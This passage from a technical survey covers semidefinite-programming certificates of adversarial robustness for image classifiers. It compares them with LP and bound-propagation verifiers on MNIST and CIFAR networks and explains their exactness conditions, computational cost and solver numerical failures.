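For the SDP, let S be the sum of the squared lengths of the m vectors **z**_i. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total output is at most √m·√S. The ReLU equation makes ‖**z**_i‖² equal to **z**_i · **p**_i for every unit. Summing over the units and applying Cauchy–Schwarz again shows that √S is at most √(Σ‖**p**_i‖²). The weight matrix W produces the **p**_i from d pixel vectors of length at most 1, so this root is at most ‖W‖√d, where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. The total output is therefore at most √(md)·‖W‖. A random sign matrix almost always has a spectral norm of order √m + √d, which gives a bound of order m√d + d√m.

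With 784 pixels and 500 hidden units, ‖W‖ is about 50, so the SDP's bound is at most about 32,000 and the LP's is at least 196,000. An attacker who sets each pixel to the sign of the sum of its weights gets an output of about 14,000 or more. The SDP's bound is therefore at most about 2.3 times the true maximum, and the LP's is at least 6 times the true maximum. However, training changes the weights, and a real margin mixes positive and negative output weights. The proposition therefore explains why the SDP can be far tighter, but we can't use it to predict how much tighter it will be on a trained network.

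### Three networks the SDP had no part in training

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the activation SDP on three MNIST networks that had not been trained with it, using 1,000 random test images and an l-infinity radius of 0.1. Two of the networks had one hidden layer of 500 units. One of these was trained on the gradient SDP, and Wong and Kolter had trained the other on their LP bound. The third network had hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units and was trained against PGD attacks with a radius of 0.3.

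| Network | Error under PGD | Activation SDP | LP | Gradient SDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the gradient SDP | 15% | 20% | 97% | 35% |
| Trained on the LP | 18% | 20% | 22% | 93% |
| Trained against PGD, three hidden layers | 9% | 18% | 100% | not applicable |

The three right-hand columns give certified errors. The activation SDP has the lowest error in every row, including the row for the LP-trained network, where it is lower than the bound that training minimised. The last row matters most in practice, because PGD training was the most successful defence without a proof, and neither earlier certificate gave a useful bound for a network trained that way.

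The LP is somewhat stronger than its 100% in that row suggests. To keep the comparison fair, it used the same interval limits on hidden units as the SDP, and an LP can do better with tighter limits. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* reports a certified error of 62%, which is still poor, at the same radius when the LP uses the best limits obtainable from linear programs. That result is for a different PGD-trained MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units.

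The status of 5, 2 and 9 percent of images on the three networks is unknown, because they fall between the attack error and the SDP's certified error. To see how close PGD had come to succeeding, Raghunathan's team measured the correct class's lead after the attack. It averaged 1.2 on the images that the SDP failed to certify and 4.5 on those it certified. They took this as a sign that stronger attacks might break many of the uncertified images. That is possible, but an image with a small lead is also harder to certify with any bound that is slightly loose, so a small lead doesn't show whether the image is vulnerable or the bound is too loose to certify it.

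### When is the relaxation exact?

The gap is widest on the deepest of the three networks. The networks were also trained differently, so the table alone doesn't show that depth is the cause, but a theoretical analysis also suggests that depth widens the gap. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) derives conditions under which all the vectors in the solution line up with **e**.

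His results concern a modified attack in which the attacker looks for the smallest change, in l2 length, that brings the network's hidden output within a distance ρ of a chosen target. The usual goal of getting the network to predict a rival class is the limit of this problem as ρ grows without bound and the target moves correspondingly far away.

Zhang's theorem gives the exact conditions under which the SDP is tight for a single ReLU. Suppose the original input is −1, the target output is 1, and the output must come within ρ of the target. With ρ = 0.4, the input must rise to 0.6, a change of 1.6, which the SDP matches. With ρ = 0.8, the input need only rise to 0.2, a change of 1.2, but the SDP gives 1.04. In this example, the relaxation is loose for every ρ from ½ up to 1, and exact otherwise.

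The underlying geometry is a hyperboloid, the surface that a hyperbola traces when it spins about its axis. In the vector picture, it looks like an upside-down bowl with its top on the **e** axis, at the true answer. The original input lies underneath, and the SDP computes the shortest distance from it to the surface. The bound is exact if the nearest point is the top. As ρ approaches 1, the bowl narrows and a point on its side becomes nearer, reached by a tilted vector that corresponds to no real input.

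For a whole hidden layer, Zhang proves that the relaxation is exact in two cases. In the first, which is trivial, ρ is so large that the original image already meets the target. The second requires a small ρ, an original image not too far from the target in terms of the layer's inputs, and a target in which every hidden unit has a clearly positive output. It also depends on the weight matrix, through a constant that grows when the matrix's rows are close to linearly dependent. The condition on the target is demanding because a network's response to a real image usually includes some inactive units, though Zhang calls these assumptions mild.

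In his experiments, the SDP was exact well beyond these conditions. The targets were a convolutional network's responses to other MNIST images. When only the first layer was used, the SDP was exact in 100% of trials, except at very large and very small values of ρ, where the solver had numerical trouble. It was not exact in any trial with two or more layers.

Zhang's exactness theorem for one hidden layer applies to the task of reaching a specified output. Certification concerns whether a rival class can win, and Zhang reports that the SDP is often loose in practice for that task. The theorem is therefore consistent with the two-unit network, which has one hidden layer and a loose SDP bound at (0, 0), and it doesn't prove that the certificates in the MNIST table are exact for one hidden layer.

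ReLU(ReLU(x)) again illustrates why a further layer loosens the bound so much. With the original input at −1, the target at 1 and ρ at 0.4, the SDP for a single ReLU was exact at 1.6. Writing the same function with two ReLUs lowers the bound to 1.43. In the single-layer program, the output vector must lie in a ball around the target, and the shortest vector in that ball is on the **e** axis. In the two-layer program, the inner output only has to lie outside one of the upside-down bowls. The bowl's surface includes tilted vectors that are not much longer, and these allow a smaller change to the input. Zhang's program, unlike that of Raghunathan's team, has no interval limits on hidden units, so his analysis does not show how much of this looseness such limits would remove.

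Later exactness results cover other special cases. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) studies DeepSDP, a related program that frames robustness in terms of the set of outputs a network can produce. It gives conditions for exactness with a single neuron, with one layer and an ellipsoidal set of inputs, and with one layer, a box of inputs and a diagonal weight matrix, so that each unit reads only its own input. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) derives a bound from an SDP and proves it exact for ReLUs applied directly to an l2 ball centred at zero. In that case, it improves on bound propagation, which passes limits from layer to layer, by a factor of up to the square root of the dimension.

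The newest theorem allows some interaction between units. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026), in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, consider one-layer networks in which each undecided ReLU (one that might switch within the box) shares inputs with at most one other undecided ReLU. They show that a larger relaxation is exact if the two also depend on their shared inputs through a single common combination and a further regularity condition holds. This relaxation uses products of up to four variables and belongs to a hierarchy whose higher levels use products of more. In general, the bounds approach the true value as the level rises, but the programs grow very quickly.

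The two-unit network falls outside this theorem because its units depend on the shared pixels through two different combinations, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. In a fully connected image classifier, every first-layer unit typically depends on every pixel, so three undecided units are enough to violate the sharing condition. For these networks, the main evidence for the SDP is measured certificates, and the random-weights result provides theoretical support.

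### The convex relaxation barrier

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* shows that a large family of linear programs cannot close the SDP's lead over the LP. These are layer-wise relaxations, which replace each activation function with its own convex region. For a ReLU, the smallest such region is the triangle, so no method in the family can beat the triangle LP with the best possible limits on every unit.

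Switching to a dual problem doesn't give a better bound. The dual of the relaxed problem has the same optimal value as the relaxed problem, as expected. The paper proves that, under conditions ReLU networks satisfy, the dual of the original non-convex problem also has this value.

The researchers computed the barrier to measure how far it lies from the true error. The best limits require solving two linear programs for every hidden unit, and the experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines. On the PGD-trained network with two hidden layers of 100 units, a fast approximate LP method gave a certified error of 71% at radius 0.1. The best LP reduced this to 62%, but an exact solver showed that the true worst-case error was between 16% and 34%. This left a gap of at least 27 percentage points that no layer-wise method could close. The barrier hardly mattered for the same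 architecture after LP training, when the true error was 14.5% and the best LP gave a certified error of 17.2%.

That exception limits what the barrier implies for training. The paper notes that interval bound propagation, which passes simple intervals through the network, had produced the best certified accuracy of its time when carefully tuned, even though its bounds are often much looser than the LP's. The barrier is a more serious obstacle to certifying a network that already exists.

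The name "convex barrier" is slightly misleading, because the activation SDP is also convex but is not limited by the barrier. Layer-wise methods lose information because they relax each unit over an interval, ignoring which values the units of a layer can take together. They lose more each time loose limits from one layer feed into the next, and at each unit that can switch. The SDP's matrix condition recovers part of the information lost by relaxing units separately, as the example of two vectors that could not both have length 2r showed. However, the SDP needs activation functions with a quadratic description, whereas layer-wise methods also handle others, such as taking the maximum of several values.

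A linear program can also escape the barrier, without considering several units together. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, observed that the triangle relates a unit's output only to the weighted sum p, not to the individual inputs that make up the sum. They derived the smallest convex region that relates the output to all those inputs, each with its own limits.

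On the two-unit network at (0, 0), the triangle limits the first unit's output to r plus the average of x₁ and x₂, while the tighter region limits it to r plus the smaller of the two. For the second unit, the tighter limit is r plus the smaller of x₁ and −x₂. The sum of the two outputs is then at most (r + x₂) + (r − x₂) = 2r, which is the true maximum, while the SDP gives 2.41r. So the SDP is not the tightest convex relaxation available, even in this example, where its bound is tighter than the ordinary LP's.

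Describing the tighter region can take exponentially many inequalities. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues showed how to find a violated one in time proportional to the number of inputs, so an algorithm can add them as needed. In their tests, even a fast method that used some of these inequalities certified more images than the best possible triangle LP.

A relaxation that escapes the single-neuron barrier can still be inexact. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) analysed relaxations that treat several neurons jointly and extended the barrier to what they call a "universal convex barrier". Unless P = NP, every semidefinite relaxation of polynomial size is inexact on some ReLU networks, because one that was exact on all of them would give a fast method for exact verification, which is NP-complete.

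## Why are semidefinite certificates so expensive to compute?

The activation SDP can certify networks that the LP can't, but it is slow. On the PGD-trained MNIST network with three hidden layers, it took about 25 minutes per image on a 4-core processor, even though the network had only 350 hidden units and the images were small and greyscale. The running time depends on the size of the matrix and the number of semidefinite programs to solve. On deep networks, the solver may also fail to finish.

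### The size of the matrix

The matrix for the MNIST network has one row for the constant 1, one for each pixel and one for each hidden unit, making 1,135 rows in total. It has about 1.3 million entries and takes up 10 megabytes in double precision, which uses 8 bytes per number.

The memory needed to store the matrix grows with the square of its number of rows. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the inputs account for 3,072 rows, and any hidden units add more. A colour picture of 299 × 299 pixels, a common input size for large image classifiers, accounts for 268,203 rows. The matrix for those inputs alone has 7.2 × 10¹⁰ entries and takes up 575 gigabytes, or half that if the software stores only one entry from each symmetric pair.

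### The work in each iteration

Computing a semidefinite certificate takes heavy computation as well as the memory to store the matrix. An interior-point solver starts from a matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive and adds a penalty to the objective that grows without limit as any eigenvalue approaches zero. It then improves the matrix step by step while reducing the penalty, and finds each step by solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per constraint.

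For a matrix with n rows and m constraints, Zheng, Fantuzzi and Papachristodoulou (2021), in *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization*, give the cost of one iteration as

n³m + n²m² + m³ operations and n² + m² numbers in memory,

up to constant factors. The first two terms are for setting up the linear system, which compares every constraint with every other, and the third is for solving it. The number of iterations grows with the square root of n, according to *A Faster Interior Point Method for Semidefinite Programming* (2020). Zheng and his co-authors put the practical limit of most general-purpose solvers on a regular computer at a few hundred rows and a few thousand constraints.

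The MNIST program already exceeds the first of these limits. It has three ReLU constraints for each of the 350 hidden units, one bound constraint for each of the 784 pixels and the 300 units in the first two hidden layers, and one constraint that fixes the constant. That makes 2,135 constraints, and each iteration takes about 9 trillion operations. The table applies the same count to larger inputs.

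| Program | Rows | Memory for the matrix | Operations per iteration, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 350 hidden units | 1,135 | 10 MB | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, same hidden layers | 3,423 | 94 MB | 45 |
| MNIST, one convolutional layer of 32 filters | 25,873 | 5.4 GB | 580,000 |
| 299 × 299 colour picture, inputs only | 268,204 | 575 GB | 1.1 billion |

If running time follows the operation count, the 25 minutes for MNIST become about 19 hours for CIFAR-10.

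*Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) gives much steeper growth for interior-point methods, n⁶ in time and n⁴ in memory. *Well-conditioned Primal-Dual Interior-point Method for Accurate Low-rank Semidefinite Programming* (2024) gives the same figures for programs whose number of constraints grows as n², and concludes that this growth limits n to about 200. But the 2018 certification program has only about two constraints per row, so the time per iteration grows as n⁴ and the memory as n². The MNIST runs are consistent with the lower estimate, because storing n⁴ numbers at that size would take 13 terabytes. The higher figures become relevant when researchers tighten the program with inequalities for pairs of variables, since the number of pairs grows as n².

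### Why convolutional networks are out of reach

A convolutional layer has few weights because it applies the same small filters across the whole image, but each filter produces a separate unit at each position, and the SDP needs a row for every unit. A layer of 32 filters of 5 × 5 pixels has 800 weights but 25,088 units on an MNIST image. "Unrolling" the convolution means writing it as an ordinary layer with all these units. By the operation count in the table, an SDP that took 25 minutes to solve for the small network would take about 27 years for a network with this layer.

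Raghunathan and colleagues acknowledged that off-the-shelf solvers couldn't handle unrolled convolutional networks. This was a serious gap because convolutional networks were more robust. PGD caused 9% error on the fully connected network with three hidden layers, but less than 3% on a similarly trained four-layer convolutional network. The exact solver by Tjeng and colleagues could handle convolutional networks, and it reached a certified error of 7.2% on one trained against PGD, compared with the SDP's 18% on the fully connected network. Despite its exponential worst-case running time, the exact method gave the better guarantee because it could be used on the more robust architecture.

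### From one program to a whole test set

The gradient SDP needs only one program per pair of classes, or 45 for the ten digits. Raghunathan and colleagues solved each in roughly 10 minutes, about eight hours in total, and used the same 45 bounds for all 10,000 MNIST test images.

With the activation SDP, the solver has to start again for every image and every rival class.

| Test set of 10,000 images | Gradient SDP | Activation SDP |
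|---|---|---|
| 10 classes | 45 programs | 90,000 programs |
| 1,000 classes | 499,500 programs | 9,990,000 programs |

Raghunathan's team tested 1,000 images and reported 25 minutes "per example" for the activation SDP and 5 for the LP. If the 25 minutes cover all nine rival classes, the SDP would take 174 days on the full MNIST test set using the same machine, compared with 35 days for the LP. If they cover only the program for one class, the SDP would take more than four years. The programs are independent, so many machines can share the work, but the total computation stays the same.

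With 1,000 classes, a certificate has to rule out 999 other classes. That would take 46 hours per image, even on the shorter reading of the 25 minutes and with a network no larger than the MNIST one. The gradient SDP would also lose its advantage, since its 499,500 programs would take nine and a half years at 10 minutes each.

Recent measurements confirm that both network size and the number of classes matter. Boyer and colleagues ran the activation SDP on a 64-core machine with 264 gigabytes of memory. On an MNIST network with nine layers of 100 units, checking an image against all the rival classes took an average of 6,717 seconds, or nearly two hours. With 200 units per layer, it took 48,817 seconds, or 13.6 hours, a roughly sevenfold increase, as expected from the operation count.

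On CIFAR-100, the solver failed on the 2018 program. Two later versions that still use one program per rival class took 20 and 26 hours for a single image. With 100 classes, each image needs 99 programs, which took an average of only 12 to 16 minutes each, so most of the total comes from the number of classes. Boyer and colleagues describe the faster version's running time as growing exponentially with the number of classes, but the number of programs per image grows only linearly. Their own method handles all rival classes in one program.

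### When the solver has no room to move

*Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the amount of computation may not be the main reason semidefinite verifiers see limited use. It finds that the semidefinite programs for deep networks often lack strict feasibility, a property that interior-point solvers rely on.

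A program is strictly feasible if at least one matrix satisfies all the constraints and has only positive eigenvalues. In the vector picture, this means the vectors for the constant, the pixels and the units can all be linearly independent. An actual image never produces such a matrix, because all its vectors lie along a single line. The solver therefore moves through the extra space that the relaxation adds, and it has difficulty if that space is very small.

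A unit whose output z has upper and lower limits of 0 illustrates the problem. The condition on its square becomes P[z²] ≤ 0, so its vector has length zero and the matrix must have a zero eigenvalue. The largest possible value of P[z] is 0. The dual program assigns a multiplier μ to the condition, and every positive μ gives a valid bound, but the best bound for a given μ is 1/(4μ), which is never 0 for finite μ. A solver therefore keeps increasing μ to tighten the bound, and in a large program rounding errors can overwhelm the calculation before the bound is close enough to 0.

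Verification software usually deletes units whose computed upper limit is zero, and Ueda's team did the same. They argue that fast bounding methods miss some inactive units, and that even one missed unit can destroy strict feasibility. However, their proof requires the computed limit to be zero. A missed unit has a positive computed limit, so its vector can still have nonzero length, and the argument does not explain the failures they measured after deleting the identified units.

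Their second argument is that one unit with very small weights is enough to keep the matrix's smallest eigenvalue close to zero. That eigenvalue cannot exceed the squared length of any unit's vector, which is at most (1 + T)‖w‖², where w contains the unit's incoming weights and its constant, and T is an upper limit on the total squared length of the vectors in the previous layer. Deeper networks have more units, so they are more likely to contain one like this. This makes the loss plausible but does not establish how quickly it happens.

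To measure the room inside the feasible set, Ueda's team computed the largest value that the smallest eigenvalue of a feasible matrix could take. They used networks with 20 units per layer and MNIST images reduced to 5 × 5 pixels. The average fell from 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ with two layers to 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ with eight. With ten layers, a solver using 512-bit arithmetic finished only 18% of the problems and returned slightly negative averages. The true value can't be negative, since any real image gives a feasible matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is zero. The results therefore don't show whether the room has disappeared or is just too small to detect, though either would hinder a solver.

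### How often solving failed, and what helped

A second experiment used full-size MNIST images and ordinary double precision, with 50 problems at each of seven depths. Ueda's team counted a problem as solved if the primal and dual values agreed to within 10⁻⁶. They compared the 2018 activation SDP with five modified versions, two of which helped substantially:

| Layers | 2018 program | Tolerance in the ReLU equation | No limits on hidden units |
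|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 78% | 100% |
| 16 | 0% | 24% | 66% |

Matrix size does not explain these failures. A ten-layer network with 20 units per layer has a matrix of 985 rows, fewer than the 1,135 that Raghunathan's team handled in 2018.

The 2018 program failed on 144 of the 350 problems (41%). Removing the interval limits on hidden units solved 127 of these (88%). Allowing the ReLU equation to be off by up to 0.01 also helped, but it loosened the bounds considerably. Replacing the ReLU with a slightly different function did not help much, and neither did two ways of rescaling the problem.

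Ueda and colleagues conclude that the limits on hidden units are unnecessary and even harmful, since removing them caused little loss in the optimal value. This conflicts with the 2018 finding that certified error on the PGD-trained MNIST network rose above 90% without the limits, but the two studies measured different things. Ueda and colleagues' comparison covers only problems that all the methods solved, which excludes most of the deep networks, and they do not report how many images each method certified. Their networks were also narrower and were not adversarially trained. Removing the limits clearly helps the solver finish, but the resulting bound can still be too loose to certify anything.

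The claim that the problem affects all networks is also less well supported than the results on depth. Ueda's team tested one problem on each of four networks from earlier verification work and described the smallest eigenvalue as at or near zero in every case. But on two of the networks, both with two layers, it was 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ and 5.3 × 10⁻⁵. Both values are higher than the two-layer average in the team's first experiment, where the solver finished 98% of the problems. The nine-layer network gave a negative value, −1.8 × 10⁻⁴, which fits the pattern of numerical trouble in deeper networks.

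Numerical errors also affect whether a computed bound counts as a proof. Ueda and colleagues avoided MOSEK, the commercial solver that Raghunathan's and Boyer's teams both used for their activation-SDP results, because its settings allow small constraint violations and possibly slightly negative eigenvalues. These errors matter little when the margin is large, but a strict certificate requires checking the dual solution and adding an allowance for any remaining violation.

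The standard remedy for a program without strict feasibility is facial reduction, which rewrites it as an equivalent smaller program that is strictly feasible. Ueda's team did not try it, because finding the smaller program requires solving further SDPs, which may themselves be unstable. They also expect the lack of strict feasibility to cause more problems for first-order methods, which replace the large linear system with many steps that each take little computation, but they tested only interior-point solvers.

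## How far have newer algorithms carried semidefinite certification?

Since 2018 researchers have tried other solvers for the activation SDP, split its matrix into smaller blocks, and added parts of the semidefinite bound to much faster methods. Solvers for the full program still handle no more than roughly 10,000 neurons. The faster hybrid methods have handled 65,000, but they discard most of the matrix.

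### Replacing the interior-point solver

In 2020 Dathathri and colleagues applied the dual approach of the gradient SDP to the activation SDP. Their algorithm attaches a multiplier to each constraint and improves them by gradient steps. The search can again stop at any time and still give a valid bound. The Lanczos method again finds the largest eigenvalue. Because the matrix is built from the network's weights, multiplying it by a vector takes a forward and a backward pass through the network, so the software never stores the matrix or unrolls a convolution.

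Storing a vector instead of the full matrix saves a lot of memory. For an MNIST network with one convolutional layer of 32 filters, the matrix takes up 5.4 gigabytes, while a vector with one entry per row takes up 0.2 megabytes. Dathathri's team raised the share of inputs certified as robust to l-infinity attacks from 1% to 88% on an MNIST network and from 6% to 40% on a CIFAR-10 network, although neither network had been trained to be easy to verify. The method loses some precision because first-order steps approach the optimum slowly, and stopping early gives a looser bound than an interior-point solver would.

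Chiu and Zhang (2023), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, shrink the matrix variable instead. They write P as VVᵀ, where V has one row per variable but only a few columns. VVᵀ can't have negative eigenvalues, so the hardest constraint holds automatically. In the vector picture, this limits the vectors to a few dimensions. The new problem is not convex, so the search may get stuck. A candidate P is also not a certificate by itself, so the certificate has to come from the corresponding dual multipliers.

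The low-rank method is very tight on networks small enough for it to handle. On an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units, *SDP-CROWN* reports that the low-rank method certified 53% of 200 images at l2 radius 1.0, close to the upper limit of 54% set by PGD attacks. Each image took about 18 minutes, and the time grows with the cube of the number of units. The same comparison could not include the method on any of eight convolutional networks.

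### Splitting the matrix by layers

The constraints of the activation SDP involve only products of units in the same layer or in adjacent layers. The matrix also has entries for products of units in more distant layers, such as layers 1 and 5, but a theorem about chordal graphs (graphs in which every loop of four or more nodes has an edge joining two non-consecutive nodes) allows these entries to be left out. If the block for each pair of adjacent layers has no negative eigenvalues, and the blocks agree where they overlap, the missing entries can always be filled in so that the full matrix has no negative eigenvalues either. Replacing the full matrix with these blocks therefore leaves the relaxation equally tight.

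Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues (2021) built a verifier on this idea in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts*. For an MNIST network with nine hidden layers of 100 units, it replaces one matrix of 1,685 rows with one block of 885 rows and eight of 201. They also added the upper line of the LP's triangle as a constraint.

Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio (2022) tightened the relaxation further in *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations*. If a unit z is at most u and another unit z′ is at least l′, then (u − z)(z′ − l′) ≥ 0. Expanding the product gives a condition that is linear in the entries of P, so it can be added to the program as a constraint, or cut. The number of such cuts grows with the square of the layer width, so using all of them would take too much computation.

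Boyer and colleagues ran these methods and their own on the same machine. The table shows how many of the network's correctly classified images each method certified, and the average time per image over all rival classes.

| Network and l-infinity radius | 2018 program | Layer-wise blocks | Blocks with 10% of the product cuts | One program for all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 9 layers of 100, r = 0.026 | 6,717 s | 41 of 96, 559 s | 41 of 96, 3,699 s | 25 of 96, 5,896 s |
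| MNIST, 9 layers of 200, r = 0.015 | 48,817 s | 56 of 100, 906 s | 56 of 100, 12,184 s | 71 of 100, 5,054 s |
| CIFAR-100, r = 0.001 | solver failed | 72,136 s (one image) | 92,776 s (one image) | 121 of 139, 2,091 s |

Splitting the matrix made certification 12 times faster on the narrower MNIST network and 54 times faster on the wider one. Removing units that stay inactive contributed to the speedup. The product cuts look much less useful. On both MNIST networks they left the certified count unchanged and increased the time by factors of 7 and 13, although Boyer and colleagues write that the cuts improve the certified share.

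### All rival classes in one program

The last column of the table is the method that Boyer's team proposed. It gives each rival class j a variable β_j, which is 1 for the rival that comes closest to winning and 0 for the others, and minimises

(score of the correct class) − Σ β_j · (score of class j).

If the variables are exactly 0 or 1, the minimum equals the smallest margin over all rivals. The relaxation adds the β_j to the last block of the matrix, so that the matrix has entries for their products with the last layer's units. For CIFAR-100, one program with at most 99 extra rows replaces 99 programs.

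Merging the classes cannot tighten the bound by itself. The lowest-valued solution among the separate programs is also feasible in the merged program, with the matching β_j set to 1, so the merged minimum can't be higher than that value. The merged program can only do better if the time it saves allows more cuts. That probably explains the result on the wider MNIST network, where the merged program certified 71 images using 60% of the product cuts, while the separate programs certified 56 using 10%.

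A second change, pruning, saves time but loosens the relaxation. A unit that stays active throughout the ball is a fixed linear function of the layer before, so the method deletes the unit and substitutes the function. This creates products between non-adjacent layers, which the blocks do not contain, so the method replaces each product with upper and lower bounds. In a separate test, pruning cut the merged program's time by more than 60% when stable active units outnumbered undecided ones by at least 1.5 to 1. But it also lost certificates on the narrower MNIST network, where the merged program certified only 25 images even with all of the product cuts, while the layer-wise method from 2021 certified 41 in a tenth of the time.

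The clear gain is in handling many classes. On CIFAR-100 the time per image fell from 20 hours to 35 minutes. The team also combined three datasets, one each of letters, Japanese characters and clothing, into a single dataset with 67 classes. The merged program's running time stayed stable as the number of classes rose from 5 to 67.

The networks remain small and fully connected, and the CIFAR-100 result is weaker than it first appears. The network classified only 139 of 1,000 images correctly, so certifying 121 of them gives a certified accuracy of 12%. The radius of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step on the 256-level scale of an 8-bit image, so an attacker who has to submit an image in that format could not make a change that small.

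### Linear bound propagation

The fastest verifiers use linear bound propagation, which avoids solving an optimisation program over all the units at once. It starts from the margin, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, and works backwards, replacing each ReLU with a straight line. If the ReLU's output has a positive weight in the sum, the line must lie below the ReLU, and any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 will do. If the weight is negative, the line must lie above the ReLU, and the method uses the upper side of the LP's triangle. The margin is then at least a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant.

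Repeating this for every layer leads back to the pixels and gives

margin ≥ g · x + h for every x in the ball.

The right-hand side is linear, so its minimum follows from the formula for linear classifiers. Each such calculation takes about as much work as a backward pass through the network. The verifier α-CROWN improves the bound by adjusting the free slopes with gradient steps. Its successor, β-CROWN, adds branch and bound, which splits the problem according to whether an undecided unit is active or inactive and bounds each case separately. Without such splitting, bound propagation is subject to the convex relaxation barrier.

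Bound propagation works well against l-infinity attacks but poorly against l2 attacks. The lines that bound each unit must be valid over an interval, and together these intervals form a box. An l2 ball of radius r fits inside a box of half-width r, but in n dimensions the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. With 784 pixels, the lines must hold for perturbations up to 28 times the allowed length.

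The two-unit network h(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) shows the effect at (0, 0). An l2 attacker with radius r can raise h to at most 2r. Each unit's input p ranges from −√2·r to √2·r, so the line that bounds its ReLU from above is p/2 + r/√2. Adding the two lines gives an upper bound on h of x₁ + √2·r, which can reach about 2.41r.

### One extra number per layer

SDP-CROWN keeps the lines' slopes but reduces the constant. In the example, each line touches its ReLU only at the ends of the interval. Both lines can touch at once only if both ReLU inputs have size √2·r, which would make the vector of inputs 2r long. But the first layer stretches every perturbation by exactly √2, so that vector's length is at most √2·r. The sum of the two lines can therefore be lowered and still be an upper bound on h. SDP-CROWN lowers it to x₁ + r, whose maximum is 2r, the exact answer. If the correct class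 has a margin of 1, the certified l2 radius rises from 0.414 to 0.5.

The lower constant comes from a semidefinite program for a single layer. Suppose the layer's inputs lie in a ball of radius ρ centred at zero, and let s be the list of slopes that contribute to the constant. Ordinary bound propagation adds ρ times the l1 norm of s. SDP-CROWN attaches one multiplier, λ, to the condition that the squared lengths of the inputs add up to at most ρ², and adds

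½(λρ² + ‖s‖²/λ).

Every positive λ gives a valid bound, as with the other duals. In the example, ρ² is 2r² and ‖s‖² is ½, so λ = 1/r adds 1.25r. The best choice, λ = 1/(2r), adds r. With the best λ, the constant is ρ times the l2 norm of s, which produces the gain of up to a factor of √n. The formula for balls centred elsewhere is similar, but the gain is not guaranteed for them.

A full SDP has an entry for every pair of units in a layer. SDP-CROWN replaces all these entries with a single parameter, λ, and links the units only by limiting their total squared length. This limit confines them to a ball whose radius is the attack radius multiplied by the spectral norms of the preceding layers. The ball does not help as much against l-infinity attacks, for which a box is already the right shape.

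The paper tested nine networks on a single graphics processor, using the first 200 test images. The table shows certified accuracy and time per image for four of them. "Product of norms" is the simple certificate that multiplies the spectral norms of all the layers.

| Network | l2 radius | Limit from PGD | α-CROWN | Product of norms | SDP-CROWN | Low-rank SDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 994 neurons | 1.0 | 54% | 1.5% (1.2 s) | 29% | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 53% (0.3 h) |
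| MNIST, convolutional, 48,858 neurons | 0.3 | 84% | 0% (66 s) | 77% | 79.5% (88 s) | too slow |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 15,876 neurons | 0.094 | 59.5% | 0% (8.7 s) | 33% | 49.5% (16 s) | too slow |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 65,546 neurons | 0.031 | 72.5% | 2.5% (47 s) | 47.5% | 63.5% (73 s) | too slow |

SDP-CROWN certifies far more images than bound propagation on all four networks. On the largest, three verifiers that add branch and bound to bound propagation certified at most 6% of images, even with nearly five minutes per image. A dense SDP matrix for that network would take up 34 gigabytes before the solver started.

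The evidence that SDP-CROWN approaches the tightness of a full SDP is weaker. The two were compared directly on only one network, where SDP-CROWN certified 32.5% of images and the low-rank SDP certified 53%. Branch and bound with extra cuts also certified more than SDP-CROWN, at 41%, but took 173 seconds per image.

The results also depend on the choice of networks. The researchers retrained all nine to have a Lipschitz constant of at most about 1, so that the task would not be hopeless for any verifier. That training keeps the balls small from layer to layer, which suits SDP-CROWN and explains why multiplying norms, which takes almost no time, does so well. It also reduced accuracy, and the fully connected MNIST network classified only 79% of unaltered digits correctly. The radius for the largest network is also small. An l2 perturbation of length 0.031 can change one colour value of one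 pixel by 8 steps out of 255, or all 3,072 values by about a seventh of a step each.

### Bounding the Lipschitz constant

A semidefinite program can also give a tighter Lipschitz bound than the product of the layers' spectral norms. That product is tight only if each layer's output points in the direction that the next layer stretches most, which rarely happens. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, which bounds the Lipschitz constant of all the layers together.

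Take a network f(x) = V ReLU(Wx) and any two inputs. Let Δx be the difference between the inputs, Δp the difference between the values entering the ReLUs, and Δz the difference between the values leaving them. The slope of a ReLU is between 0 and 1, so each Δz_i lies between 0 and Δp_i, and Δz_i(Δp_i − Δz_i) is never negative. Now look for non-negative multipliers t_i such that

L²‖Δx‖² − ‖VΔz‖² ≥ 2 Σ t_i Δz_i(Δp_i − Δz_i)

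for all Δx and Δz. If they exist, the left side is never negative, so the output changes by at most L times the length of the perturbation. Moving everything to one side turns the inequality into the condition that a matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The entries of that matrix are linear in L² and the t_i, so an SDP can find the smallest L that works.

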